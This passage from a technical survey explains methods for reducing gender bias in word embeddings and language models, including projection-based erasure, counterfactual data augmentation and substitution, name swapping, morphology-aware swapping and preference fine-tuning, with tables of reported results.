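That result assumes that gender is statistically independent of everything worth keeping. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, though in their simulations small departures from independence did only a little harm. If the content worth keeping reveals gender, no method can preserve all of it and erase gender completely. For example, knowing that someone is a nurse makes it more likely that the person is a woman.

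### Erasure inside language models

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended hard debiasing to language models. Its method, SentenceDebias, takes sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and film reviews, and swaps words such as "he" and "she" to make matching versions. It then finds the main directions in which the model's vectors for these sentences vary, and subtracts each new sentence vector's projection onto them.

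On BERT, the average size of the SEAT effects fell from 0.354 to 0.256. One version of the career and family test went from 0.477 to −0.096, but another went from 0.108 to −0.437, a larger association in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues say they couldn't identify all the sentences that should keep their gender, so they debiased every sentence, which would remove gender even from "she gave birth to me".

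SentenceDebias changes the vector that comes out of the model. Erasing gender at an earlier layer is harder because the later layers are nonlinear and can turn a pattern like the one in the toy vectors back into a linearly readable one. Changing one layer also changes the input to all the later ones, so erasers fitted to the unmodified model may no longer work. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, pass the altered vectors on, and fit it again at each following layer. They tested this procedure, concept scrubbing, on parts of speech rather than gender. Scrubbing made the models much worse at predicting text, while erasing random directions had little effect.

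Later layers also strengthen gender information in unmodified models. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, measured how easily a classifier could learn gender from each layer of BERT and similar models. The signal weakened through most of the layers, then rose to its peak in the last. Debiasing methods applied to already trained models, including one based on projection, mostly failed to remove it. The study covered only models that turn text into vectors, so chatbots may follow a different pattern.

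### Keeping factual gender

Erasing all gender information is the wrong goal for a system that has to write "she" after "the queen". In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) try to separate gender stereotypes from factual gender information. Their method, 2DAMA, is meant to make "he" and "she" about equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because" but keep "he" likely after "The king laughed because".

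2DAMA edits the weights in about a third of a model's layers, in the upper middle. It uses two sets of prompts, one with 219 stereotyped professions and one with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". For each layer, it finds the dimensions that vary with the stereotyped prompts and compares how strongly each is linked to stereotype and to factual gender. It then applies a modified LEACE that spares the dimensions whose link to stereotype, relative to their link to factual gender, falls below a threshold. The edit becomes part of the weights, so the model needs no extra step when it runs.

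Limisiewicz and colleagues tested 2DAMA on Llama 2 and Llama 3, two older open models from Meta. For professions not used in debiasing, they measured the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" and estimated how strongly it depended on stereotype and on factual gender. The table gives the two coefficients, and a higher number means a stronger influence.

| Model | Measure | Original | LEACE only | 2DAMA |
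|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Stereotype | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 |
| | Factual gender | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Stereotype | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| | Factual gender | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Stereotype | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 |
| | Factual gender | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

2DAMA roughly halved the influence of stereotype, but it also cut the influence of factual gender by 36% to 40%. It preserved more factual gender than LEACE alone but also left more stereotype. This trade-off was clearly favorable only in the larger Llama 2. In Llama 3, LEACE alone left factual gender stronger relative to stereotype than 2DAMA did. General abilities declined slightly, with scores on two sets of reasoning questions falling by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

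In the edited layers of the larger Llama 2, 2DAMA removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotype but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender, which shows how entangled the two signals are. Limisiewicz and colleagues had proved that the method would leave factual gender intact if the two signals occupied separate dimensions and met a further independence condition, but they considered this unlikely in a real model. Removing about 99% of the stereotype signal from twelve layers only halved its influence on the pronouns. The rest presumably reaches the output by other routes, such as the unedited layers.

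Translation gives a more practical test, because German and Czech mark gender on the names of professions. Limisiewicz and colleagues applied the method to ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2. The stereotype gap is the model's score on sentences that fit a stereotype minus its score on sentences that contradict it. The male–female gap is its score on sentences about men minus its score on sentences about women.

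| Version | German: stereotype gap | German: male–female gap | Czech: stereotype gap | Czech: male–female gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| LEACE only | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, threshold 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, threshold 1.00 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

With the stricter threshold of 0.05, 2DAMA worked fairly well in German. It reduced the stereotype gap by about a quarter and barely changed the male–female gap. In Czech, it reduced the stereotype gap by nearly a third, but the male–female gap grew from 2.1 to 14.6. Raising the threshold to protect more factual gender information halved that gap but undid about half of the improvement on stereotypes. In German, raising the threshold left the model doing worse on men than on women.

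## Swapping gendered words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) addresses stereotypes in the training text, before they reach the vectors. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed adding a copy of the text with the gendered words swapped, so that the system trains on both "The woman cleaned the kitchen" and "The man cleaned the kitchen". Unlike projection, CDA doesn't require locating gender in the vectors.

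### The procedure

CDA starts with a list of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress". A program goes through the text and replaces each listed word with its partner. If the training examples have labels, the copies keep them. Writing D for the original examples, each a text x with a label y, and c for the swap, the new training set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y)}

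A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to can be trained on labelled sentences. In "The doctor ran because he is late", the label links "he" to "the doctor". Gender swapping adds a copy of the sentence with "she" in place of "he" and keeps the same link, so this pair gives the program no basis for treating the two pronouns differently.

Some swaps depend on grammar. "Her" corresponds to both "his" and "him", so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues choose between them using part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role. They also leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a name, so that "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". They call swapping with these rules the grammatical intervention, and swapping without them the naive intervention.

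Suppose a text contains 90 sentences that link "nurse" with "she" and 10 that link it with "he". A copy with the gendered words swapped contains 10 with "she" and 90 with "he", so the combined text has 100 of each. The links between "nurse" and "hospital" double along with everything else, which preserves the ordinary meaning of "nurse".

The naive version balances how often every neutral word appears near the listed male and female words. If "she" appeared near "hospital" more often than "he" did in the original text, adding the swapped copy cancels that difference. "He" and "she" remain distinguishable because "he" still occurs with "man" and "she" with "woman". But gendered words missing from the swap list, including first names, keep their old contexts.

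### Effects on pronouns and predictions

Lu and colleagues tested CDA on two programs that resolve pronouns, one with a fixed embedding and one that adjusts its embedding during training. They measured bias with 20 sentence templates, such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late". For each occupation, they averaged the difference between the program's scores for "he" and "she" across the templates, then averaged the absolute values of these differences over all occupations. The table gives the change in bias.

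| Treatment | Fixed embedding | Adjustable embedding |
|---|---|---|
| CDA | −66% | −68% |
| Hard debiasing before training | −32% | −15% |
| Hard debiasing after training | | −69% |
| CDA, with hard debiasing before training | −83% | −75% |
| CDA, with hard debiasing after training | | −31% |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changed neither program's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Hard debiasing before training barely reduced the second program's bias, because training on the original text restored it. Hard debiasing after training removed more bias but lowered accuracy by about three points, because the rest of the program had been trained with the old vectors. Combining CDA with hard debiasing after training overcorrected, so the program favoured "she" across the occupations as a whole.

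Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model on 36,718 sentences from Wikipedia, about 7,600 of which contained a gendered word. They measured how much the probability of an occupation changed between openings such as "He is a" and "She is a". The grammatical version of CDA reduced this bias by 46% and the naive version by 85%. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting unseen text, increased only from 83.4 to 84.0 with the grammatical version and to 83.6 with the naive version. Hard debiasing of the trained model raised perplexity to 1,128, which made the model almost useless.

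The naive version swaps words in the same way as the test, and Lu and colleagues say one would expect it to neutralise the measured bias completely, so the 85% doesn't show that it is the better method. The experiment is more informative about when bias appears. Without CDA, bias grew as the model got better at predicting its training text, but with naive CDA it grew briefly and then fell to almost zero.

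*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) describes a similar method, developed independently. It tested three types of program for working out who a pronoun refers to. On average, they scored 21.1 points higher on sentences that matched gender stereotypes than on sentences that went against them. Combining gender-swapped training data with debiased embeddings removed this gap without significantly affecting performance on existing datasets.

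### Substituting instead of copying

Hall Maudslay and colleagues thought that copying the text might harm an embedding because, unlike in natural writing, nearly every word in the doubled text occurs an even number of times and none occurs just once. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), swaps the gendered words in a random half of the documents without adding text. Swapping the words throughout a document keeps a person's gender consistent from one sentence to the next.

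If a corpus has 90 sentences about nurses with "she" and 10 with "he", CDS produces about 50 of each. The exact split varies because CDS chooses at random which documents to swap. If every sentence is in a separate document, between 40 and 60 will contain "she" about 95% of the time. If many of the sentences come from a few long documents, the imbalance can be larger, so a rare word may remain noticeably skewed toward one gender.

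Training is also faster with CDS than with CDA, since word2vec's training time grows in proportion to the amount of text. The difference is larger when treating several attributes. With three two-way swaps, CDA would include every combination and make the text eight times as long, while CDS would leave its length unchanged.

CDS scored better than the equivalent form of CDA in most of the tests below, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that no experiment had shown that duplication does harm. The computation CDS saves is therefore a firmer reason to choose it than the more natural word counts it produces.

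### Swapping first names

Leaving gendered words unchanged when they refer to a named person avoids turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", but it also preserves stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example of a text that introduces Tom and then says, "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies the sentence unchanged, so the augmented text links "he" with "executive" twice.

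Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) can make the proportion of men to women worse if it copies sentences about named people without swapping the gendered words. Suppose "executive" appears with "he" 80 times, always about a named man, and with "she" 20 times, 10 about named women and 10 about unnamed women. CDA repeats the 80 male sentences and the 10 about named women, and turns the other 10 into sentences about men. The totals are 170 for "he" and 30 for "she", so the male share rises from 80% to 85%. Copying every sentence unchanged would have kept it at 80%. The male share rises whenever women outnumber men among the people the text doesn't name.

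Hall Maudslay and colleagues also swap first names, a method they call the names intervention. Using US Social Security records, which list first names by gender, they paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, matching them on both frequency and how strongly each name is associated with one gender. Matching on frequency alone might pair "Taylor", which both sexes use, with "John", and a sentence about a man called Taylor would then become one about John without changing gender. Matching on gender association alone could pair "James" with the much rarer "Sybil". "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts where "James" had appeared, and so become associated with male contexts.

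To balance the two criteria, the researchers plotted each name by how often it occurs for its main gender and for the other gender. A standard matching algorithm then paired male and female names to minimize the total distance between paired names. Another program identified when words such as "Rose" and "Mark" were used as names, to avoid swapping the flower or the verb.

### Eight treatments on news and Wikipedia

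Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on English Gigaword, a large collection of news text, and on Wikipedia. They compared untreated embeddings with embeddings given one of eight treatments, five that swap words in the text and three forms of hard debiasing. The table gives WEAT effect sizes for the association of gendered words with mathematics or science as opposed to the arts. Negative numbers mean that the association reversed.

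| Treatment | News: maths | News: science | Wikipedia: maths | Wikipedia: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, naive | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA, grammatical | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDA, names swapped | −0.49 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
| CDS, grammatical | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| CDS, names swapped | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Hard debiasing, one direction | −0.73 | 0.31 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
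| Hard debiasing, two directions | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Hard debiasing, two directions and names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

Swapping names helped, especially on news text. Hard debiasing did slightly better overall on these tests of direct bias, but on Wikipedia the version with added names beat every other treatment. CDS did less well on the career and family test, which uses first names. Even with names swapped, the effect size on news text fell only from 1.74 to 1.45.

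Naive CDA barely changed the Wikipedia results, which is odd because it balances the contexts of most of the gendered words in the test. CDA may have shrunk all the associations but left small differences in the same direction, which would keep the effect size high.

The names intervention had a clearer advantage on indirect bias. In Hall Maudslay and colleagues' version of the clustering test, CDS with names lowered the score by 58% on news text, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. Hard debiasing with the same names lowered it far less, so the longer word list can't fully explain the drop. Swapping a name also moves it into the other gender's contexts, which affects all the words around it.

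After CDS with names, a classifier could still recover the original lean of 88.9% of the Wikipedia words. This was the lowest share for any treatment, but less prominent gender information had survived even where the clusters had partly broken up. Some of that information may come from neutral words that share a topic. For example, swapping pronouns and names in a football report doesn't separate "coach" from "midfielder".

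CDA and CDS preserved legitimate gender information better than hard debiasing did. Hard debiasing had nearly tripled the error rate on family analogies for news text, whereas CDA and CDS produced fewer errors on these analogies than the untreated embedding. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that stereotypes had been interfering with the correct answers. The test also favours CDA because it uses pairs from the swap list, such as "nephew" and "niece". CDA gives both members of each pair mirrored contexts, which should make the difference between the two words more similar from pair to pair, and the analogy test measures this similarity.

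The treatments had little effect on general quality. On news text, agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.385 to between 0.380 and 0.382 for the methods that swap words. Tests on classifying film reviews as positive or negative were inconclusive.

### Errors in the word list

CDA's results depend on its list of word pairs, and some pairs work against its purpose. The list that Lu and colleagues published pairs "manager" with "manageress" and "murderer" with "murderess". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that this preserves a male reading of "manager", although people now use the word for both sexes.

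CDA can fail completely when it swaps a job title along with the pronoun. Suppose a text has 90 sentences linking "manager" with "he" and 10 linking it with "she". If "manager" and "manageress" are on the list of pairs to swap, the copy has 90 sentences with "manageress" and "she" and 10 with "manageress" and "he". The combined text still links "manager" with "he" 90 times and with "she" 10 times. If the pair were not on the list, "manager" would appear 100 times with each pronoun.

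The same list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", although the words in each pair differ in more than gender. Researchers still reuse such entries. For example, the swap list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) contains "manager" and "manageress".

Swapping words by dictionary can cause errors when a word has more than one meaning. Tokpo and Calders applied the dictionary from Hall Maudslay and colleagues to a biography of a woman with a bachelor's and a master's degree in accountancy. In the swapped copy, she became a man with a "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary also lacked "himself" and "herself", so another copy described Anthony as "teaching herself" to program.

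Some gendered words have no counterpart, so swapping the words around them can turn a true sentence into a false one. For example, "She breastfed her son" would become "He breastfed his daughter". A list of male and female word pairs also leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

### Languages with grammatical gender

Swapping single words works poorly in languages where other words must agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, "the skilled engineer" is "el ingeniero experto" for a man and "la ingeniera experta" for a woman. Replacing only the noun in the masculine phrase gives "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. The words that must agree also vary between languages, since Hebrew, for example, marks gender on verbs and Spanish doesn't.

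Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a four-step alternative. A program first records each word's dictionary form, grammatical features and links to other words in the sentence. It then changes the gender of a noun that refers to a person, infers which other words must change to agree with the noun, and writes those words in their new forms.

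For the third step, the program assigns each possible set of grammatical tags m₁, m₂, … a probability proportional to

Π φ(mᵢ) ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The product runs over the pairs of grammatically linked words. ψ measures how well the tags of two linked words agree, and the program learns it from sentences that linguists have annotated. φ favours leaving each word as it was. Suppose ψ is 20 when an article and its noun agree and 1 when they disagree, while φ is 3 for keeping the article's old tag and 1 for changing it. After the noun becomes feminine, changing "el" to "la" scores 20 × 1 = 20 and keeping "el" scores 1 × 3 = 3, so the change has a probability of 20/23, or about 87%.

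The program produced the correct form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew when tested on sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. It missed necessary changes more often than it made unnecessary ones. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor" masculine, because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person.

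Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of four languages, with and without the altered copies. For phrases such as "the good engineer," they measured stereotyping as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms, so 0 means the two are equally likely. The method reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

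The table uses Spanish phrases for "the good engineer" to show what simple swapping does to a model. It gives the logarithm of each phrase's probability, so a number closer to zero means a more likely phrase.

| Phrase | Original text | Simple swapping | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (correct, masculine) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (correct, feminine) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
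| El ingeniera bueno (incorrect) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

After simple swapping, the incorrect phrase was more likely than either correct one. The gap between the correct masculine and feminine phrases barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.8. (The paper gives the new gap as 6.2, which doesn't match these probabilities.) When the swap also corrected grammatical agreement, the gap fell to 2.0. Simple swapping can teach a model bad grammar without reducing the stereotype, although it did reduce stereotyping in some of the four languages.

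Even when the program handles grammatical agreement, it can't distinguish between the two meanings of the Spanish word "alemán", a German man and the German language. It also improved grammaticality less reliably in Hebrew, where its conversions were less accurate.

### Counterfactuals written by models

A language model can use context to avoid some of the errors that come from swapping words with a dictionary. Tokpo and Calders trained one to rewrite English sentences with the gender changed. No large collection of correct sentence pairs existed, so they began with dictionary swaps and repaired them. One model flagged words that looked out of place, such as "Spinster" in place of "Bachelor" in a degree title, and a second model replaced them. A classifier then discarded sentences whose gender hadn't changed.

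They trained the final rewriting model on these repaired pairs and penalized it when its output kept the original gender. A version trained on the unrepaired swaps changed the gender of biographies only about 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the full method.

Tokpo and Calders tested the rewritten text by training classifiers on it. One classifier sorted biographies into male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and the other identified toxic online comments. The researchers had skewed both datasets by gender to make any bias easier to detect. The table gives the difference between men and women in how often each classifier assigned a label correctly (true positives) or wrongly (false positives).

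| Training text | Biographies: true positives | Biographies: false positives | Comments: true positives | Comments: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
| Dictionary, without names | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Dictionary, with names | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.021 | 0.126 |
| Rewriting model | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.161 |

On biographies, the rewriting model did slightly better than the dictionary that included names, but on comments it did worse. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from swapping gender, and correcting the grammar added little. On the original comments, the classifier evidently relied almost entirely on gender, a fault much easier to correct than the stereotypes in ordinary text.

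Models also change details unrelated to gender. One rewrite turned a woman with a bachelor's degree into a man with a master's degree in nursing. Another changed "I couldn't read an article" to "I didn't even read an article". These mistakes can be fluent, so they are harder to find by skimming than a dictionary's mistakes, which are usually obvious nonsense.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model to make the swapped text more natural. Its method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words and then prompts Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to rephrase each sentence with more context. It discards the 30% of sentences that are most ambiguous for the smaller model being debiased. To estimate ambiguity, it generates several rewordings, groups those with the same meaning, and measures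 how widely the probability is spread over the different meanings. It then trains the smaller model further on the remaining sentences.

The benefit was mainly in language ability. The table gives StereoSet's stereotype score (the target is 50) and its language modelling score (higher is better).

| Version | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
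| Original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Ordinary CDA lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points and its stereotype score by 1.4 points. Context-CDA avoided most of that loss in language ability and lowered the stereotype score slightly more. Its advantage was smaller after the models were trained for three tasks that test for gender bias. BERT did better with Context-CDA than with CDA on one task and about the same on the other two, while GPT-2 did about the same with both methods on all three.

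Using a large model to add context is also risky, because such models exaggerate occupational stereotypes in the text they generate. A rewritten sentence about a female engineer might have the right pronouns and still describe her in stereotyped terms. Comparing the added descriptions of men and women before training on them would be a sensible check.

### Effects beyond gender

The names intervention pairs first names only by frequency and gender, so a swap can also change the age, ethnicity or class that a name suggests. In an example from Tokpo and Calders, it replaces "Ryan" with "Shirley", a name more typical of an older generation. Over a whole corpus, such swaps could move associations with age or ethnicity from one set of names to another. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that similar swaps might reduce racial bias, though they expect suitable pairs to be hard to find.

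The experiments with CDA described here measured only gender bias, so they can't show whether CDA affected other stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* tested four other debiasing methods on ten language models and found that reducing the targeted bias can worsen others. None of the four methods swaps words in the training text, so the result isn't evidence that CDA has such side effects, but it is a reason to test for them.

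Research on a different kind of edited text suggests one way gender swapping could cause side effects. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied sentence pairs that people had edited to change the correct label, whereas a gender swap leaves it the same. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on examples whose edits only inserted words scored 55.0% on examples where the label depended on negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of unedited data. It had learned to rely on the features the edits changed and to neglect others that mattered.

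## Fine-tuning language models against stereotypes

Few people can afford to swap the gendered words in a large language model's original training text and retrain it from scratch. Fine-tuning is cheaper because it starts from the trained model and needs far less data. All fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, and the choice of loss determines what the model learns.

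### Longer pretraining on balanced text

One method keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the text. This loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that occur in the text. If the text includes gender-swapped copies (CDA), giving "she" a higher probability than "he" near "nurse" does not lower the loss.

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared CDA with increased dropout, which needs no list of gendered words. Dropout sets a random share of a model's internal values to zero at each training step and is a standard way to stop the model from memorising its training data. Webster and colleagues raised that share to 15% for attention weights and 20% for other internal values. They suggest that these interruptions keep the model from learning some unwanted associations between words.

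The table gives their results for BERT Large. The two correlations measure how closely the model's treatment of "he" and "she" follows the share of women in each occupation. The completion rows count gender-linked words among the model's suggestions for filling a blank. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | Original | Higher dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, resolving pronouns | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
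| Correlation, judging sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Gender gap in biographies (slope) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gender-linked completions, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Gender-linked completions, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Score on the pronoun task itself | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) almost eliminated gender-linked completions after gendered nouns but hardly changed them after first names. CDA has the same weakness in word embeddings when it leaves names unchanged. Dropout reduced these completions after both nouns and names, but it lowered the score on the pronoun task by five points. Neither method made sorting biographies fairer.

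It may also matter whether a model sees the swapped text from the start of training or only at the end. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compares existing copies of BERT trained for another 50,000 steps on swapped text with copies trained on it from scratch. It uses many copies with different random starting points, and builds five programs for resolving pronouns on each, because a single model's bias score can be due to chance.

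Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that CDA and dropout removed more gender information from BERT's representations when applied during pretraining than afterwards. The results were less consistent on CrowS-Pairs, which tests the model's word probabilities and has a target score of 50. BERT Large scored 55.3 before debiasing. CDA during pretraining lowered this to 53.8, and dropout during pretraining overshot the target to 46.6. After pretraining, CDA raised the score to 56.9 and dropout to 57.6. The test has so few gender items that only the drop to 46.6 is large enough to take seriously.

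### Penalising gender inside the model

A more direct loss targets the internal representations. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, penalise any overlap between neutral words and gendered ones. Let E(t) be the model's vector for a neutral word t in some sentence, v(a) the average vector of a gendered word a, and E₀ the vectors from before fine-tuning. In simplified form, the loss is

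α Σ (v(a) · E(t))² + β Σ |E(w) − E₀(w)|²

The first sum shrinks as neutral words become perpendicular to gendered ones. The second runs over all words w and discourages other changes. α and β set the balance between the two.

In the toy embedding, "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "she" is (1, 0, 0) and "he" is (−1, 0, 0). If the terms of the loss had equal weights and "nurse" could move freely, the loss would be lowest with "nurse" at (0.2, 0.8, 0). The gender coordinate would fall by two-thirds, but the second coordinate, which represents contexts that go with gender, would stay the same. Like hard debiasing, this loss therefore leaves the gender information in that coordinate. In a real model, words share parameters, so changing one vector changes others.

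Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. Lauscher, Lueken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, insert small modules called adapters between a model's existing layers and train only those, using CDA text. Removing the adapters restores the original model. A related technique, LoRA, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a large weight matrix. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 128 contain about 1 million numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Most of the recent experiments below use LoRA or a compressed version of it.

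Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report that both approaches improved the outputs of the smaller BERT-base. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 58.0 to 53.4 with a projection method like Kaneko and Bollegala's and to 54.2 with adapters. StereoSet's combined score, which also reflects language ability, rose from 62.0 to 66.0 with projection and 64.8 with adapters. But they found that debiasing sometimes increased the gender information in a model's representations even as it reduced bias in the outputs, so a better output score does not show that the representations have become more neutral.

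### A comparison on BERT and GPT-2

By 2022, researchers had proposed many such methods but had rarely tested them side by side. Meade and colleagues compared five on several older models. For CDA and dropout, they trained the models further on English Wikipedia. INLP and SentenceDebias project gender out of the representations. The fifth, Self-Debias, does not change the weights. It gives the model a prompt that encourages discriminatory text, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the actual output.

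The table shows the results for gender. The targets are 0 for the average SEAT effect and 50 for StereoSet's stereotype score. A higher language score and lower perplexity are better.

| Version | BERT: SEAT | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: SEAT | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.620 | 60.3 | 84.2 | 0.113 | 62.7 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 0.722 | 59.6 | 83.1 | 0.480 | 64.0 | 35.3 |
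| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.7 | 83.0 | 0.476 | 63.4 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 0.204 | 57.3 | 80.6 | 0.119 | 60.2 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.4 | 84.2 | 0.251 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | | 59.3 | 84.1 | | 60.8 | 31.9 |

On BERT, the two methods that involved more training increased the bias measured by SEAT, while INLP reduced it by two-thirds. Meade and colleagues suggest that INLP and SentenceDebias do better because they try to remove all gender information.

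The GPT-2 results suggest that the extra training on Wikipedia, which CDA and dropout share, probably caused most of the increase. The two methods otherwise have little in common, yet their effect sizes differ by no more than 0.032 on each of the six SEAT tests. The extra training may also explain most of an apparent success on the racial version of SEAT, where GPT-2's average fell from 0.448 to 0.139 with CDA and to 0.162 with dropout. Testing this would require another copy of the model with the same extra training on unaltered text, which the comparison doesn't include.

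Better stereotype scores often came with worse language modelling. SentenceDebias gave GPT-2 its best stereotype score but more than doubled its perplexity, so part of the improvement may reflect damage to the model. But CDA and dropout lowered BERT's perplexity on Wikipedia text, probably because BERT had just been trained further on Wikipedia. Its StereoSet language modelling score still fell by about a point.

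Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest method because it improved the stereotype scores of BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion. But it only changes word probabilities, so it can't help someone building a classifier on the model's representations. The other methods did little damage for that use. After further training on standard language tasks, the debiased versions of BERT scored within 1.5 points of the original. Meade and colleagues think this further training lets a model relearn whatever debiasing removed, in which case it could relearn stereotypes too.

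### Training on chosen answers

Chatbots made it natural to train on answers instead of running text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. The loss falls as those answers become more likely, but it doesn't identify which answers to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds that information by using pairs of answers. Let c be the chosen answer to a prompt and r the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model currently gives an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before training. The loss for one pair is

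−log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must keep to its old behaviour. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.626 if the chosen answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, so it also falls if both answers become less likely but the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

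In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a set of about 8,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to reduce gender bias. They were dissatisfied with the best-known public dataset of this kind, in which 293 of the 3,154 preferred answers on gender were biased. They collected sexist remarks from existing datasets and passages on gender from five books, then had GPT-3.5 write a question about each and an unbiased answer. A weaker model without safety training wrote the rejected answers.

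Human checkers found that 99.7% of the chosen answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased. The rest were worse answers but not biased. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns a good deal about answering like GPT-3.5, in addition to anything it learns about avoiding gender bias.

Zhang and colleagues applied DPO to two sizes of Llama 2. People ranked the answers that three versions of each model gave to held-out questions, giving 3 points to the least biased answer and 1 to the most biased. The smaller model averaged 2.51 after training on GenderAlign, 1.91 after training on the older dataset, and 1.58 without either. The larger model's scores followed the same order.

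They also used BBQ, a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias. In one item, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. Without more information, the right answer is "can't tell." In another version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

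GenderAlign cut the smaller model's bias score on BBQ's ambiguous questions from 2.2 to 0.3. But the model answered only 30.7% of the BBQ questions correctly, and guessing among three options would give 33%, so the low score is weak evidence that the model became less biased. The larger model answered 39.2% correctly, slightly better than chance, and its bias score fell less, from 2.5 to 1.7.

### Training compared with prompting

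A developer can also just ask a model to avoid stereotypes. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of asking with four kinds of training, and judges the answers that models write rather than the probabilities behind them. It uses only BBQ's ambiguous questions and measures the share of answers that do not choose the stereotyped person.

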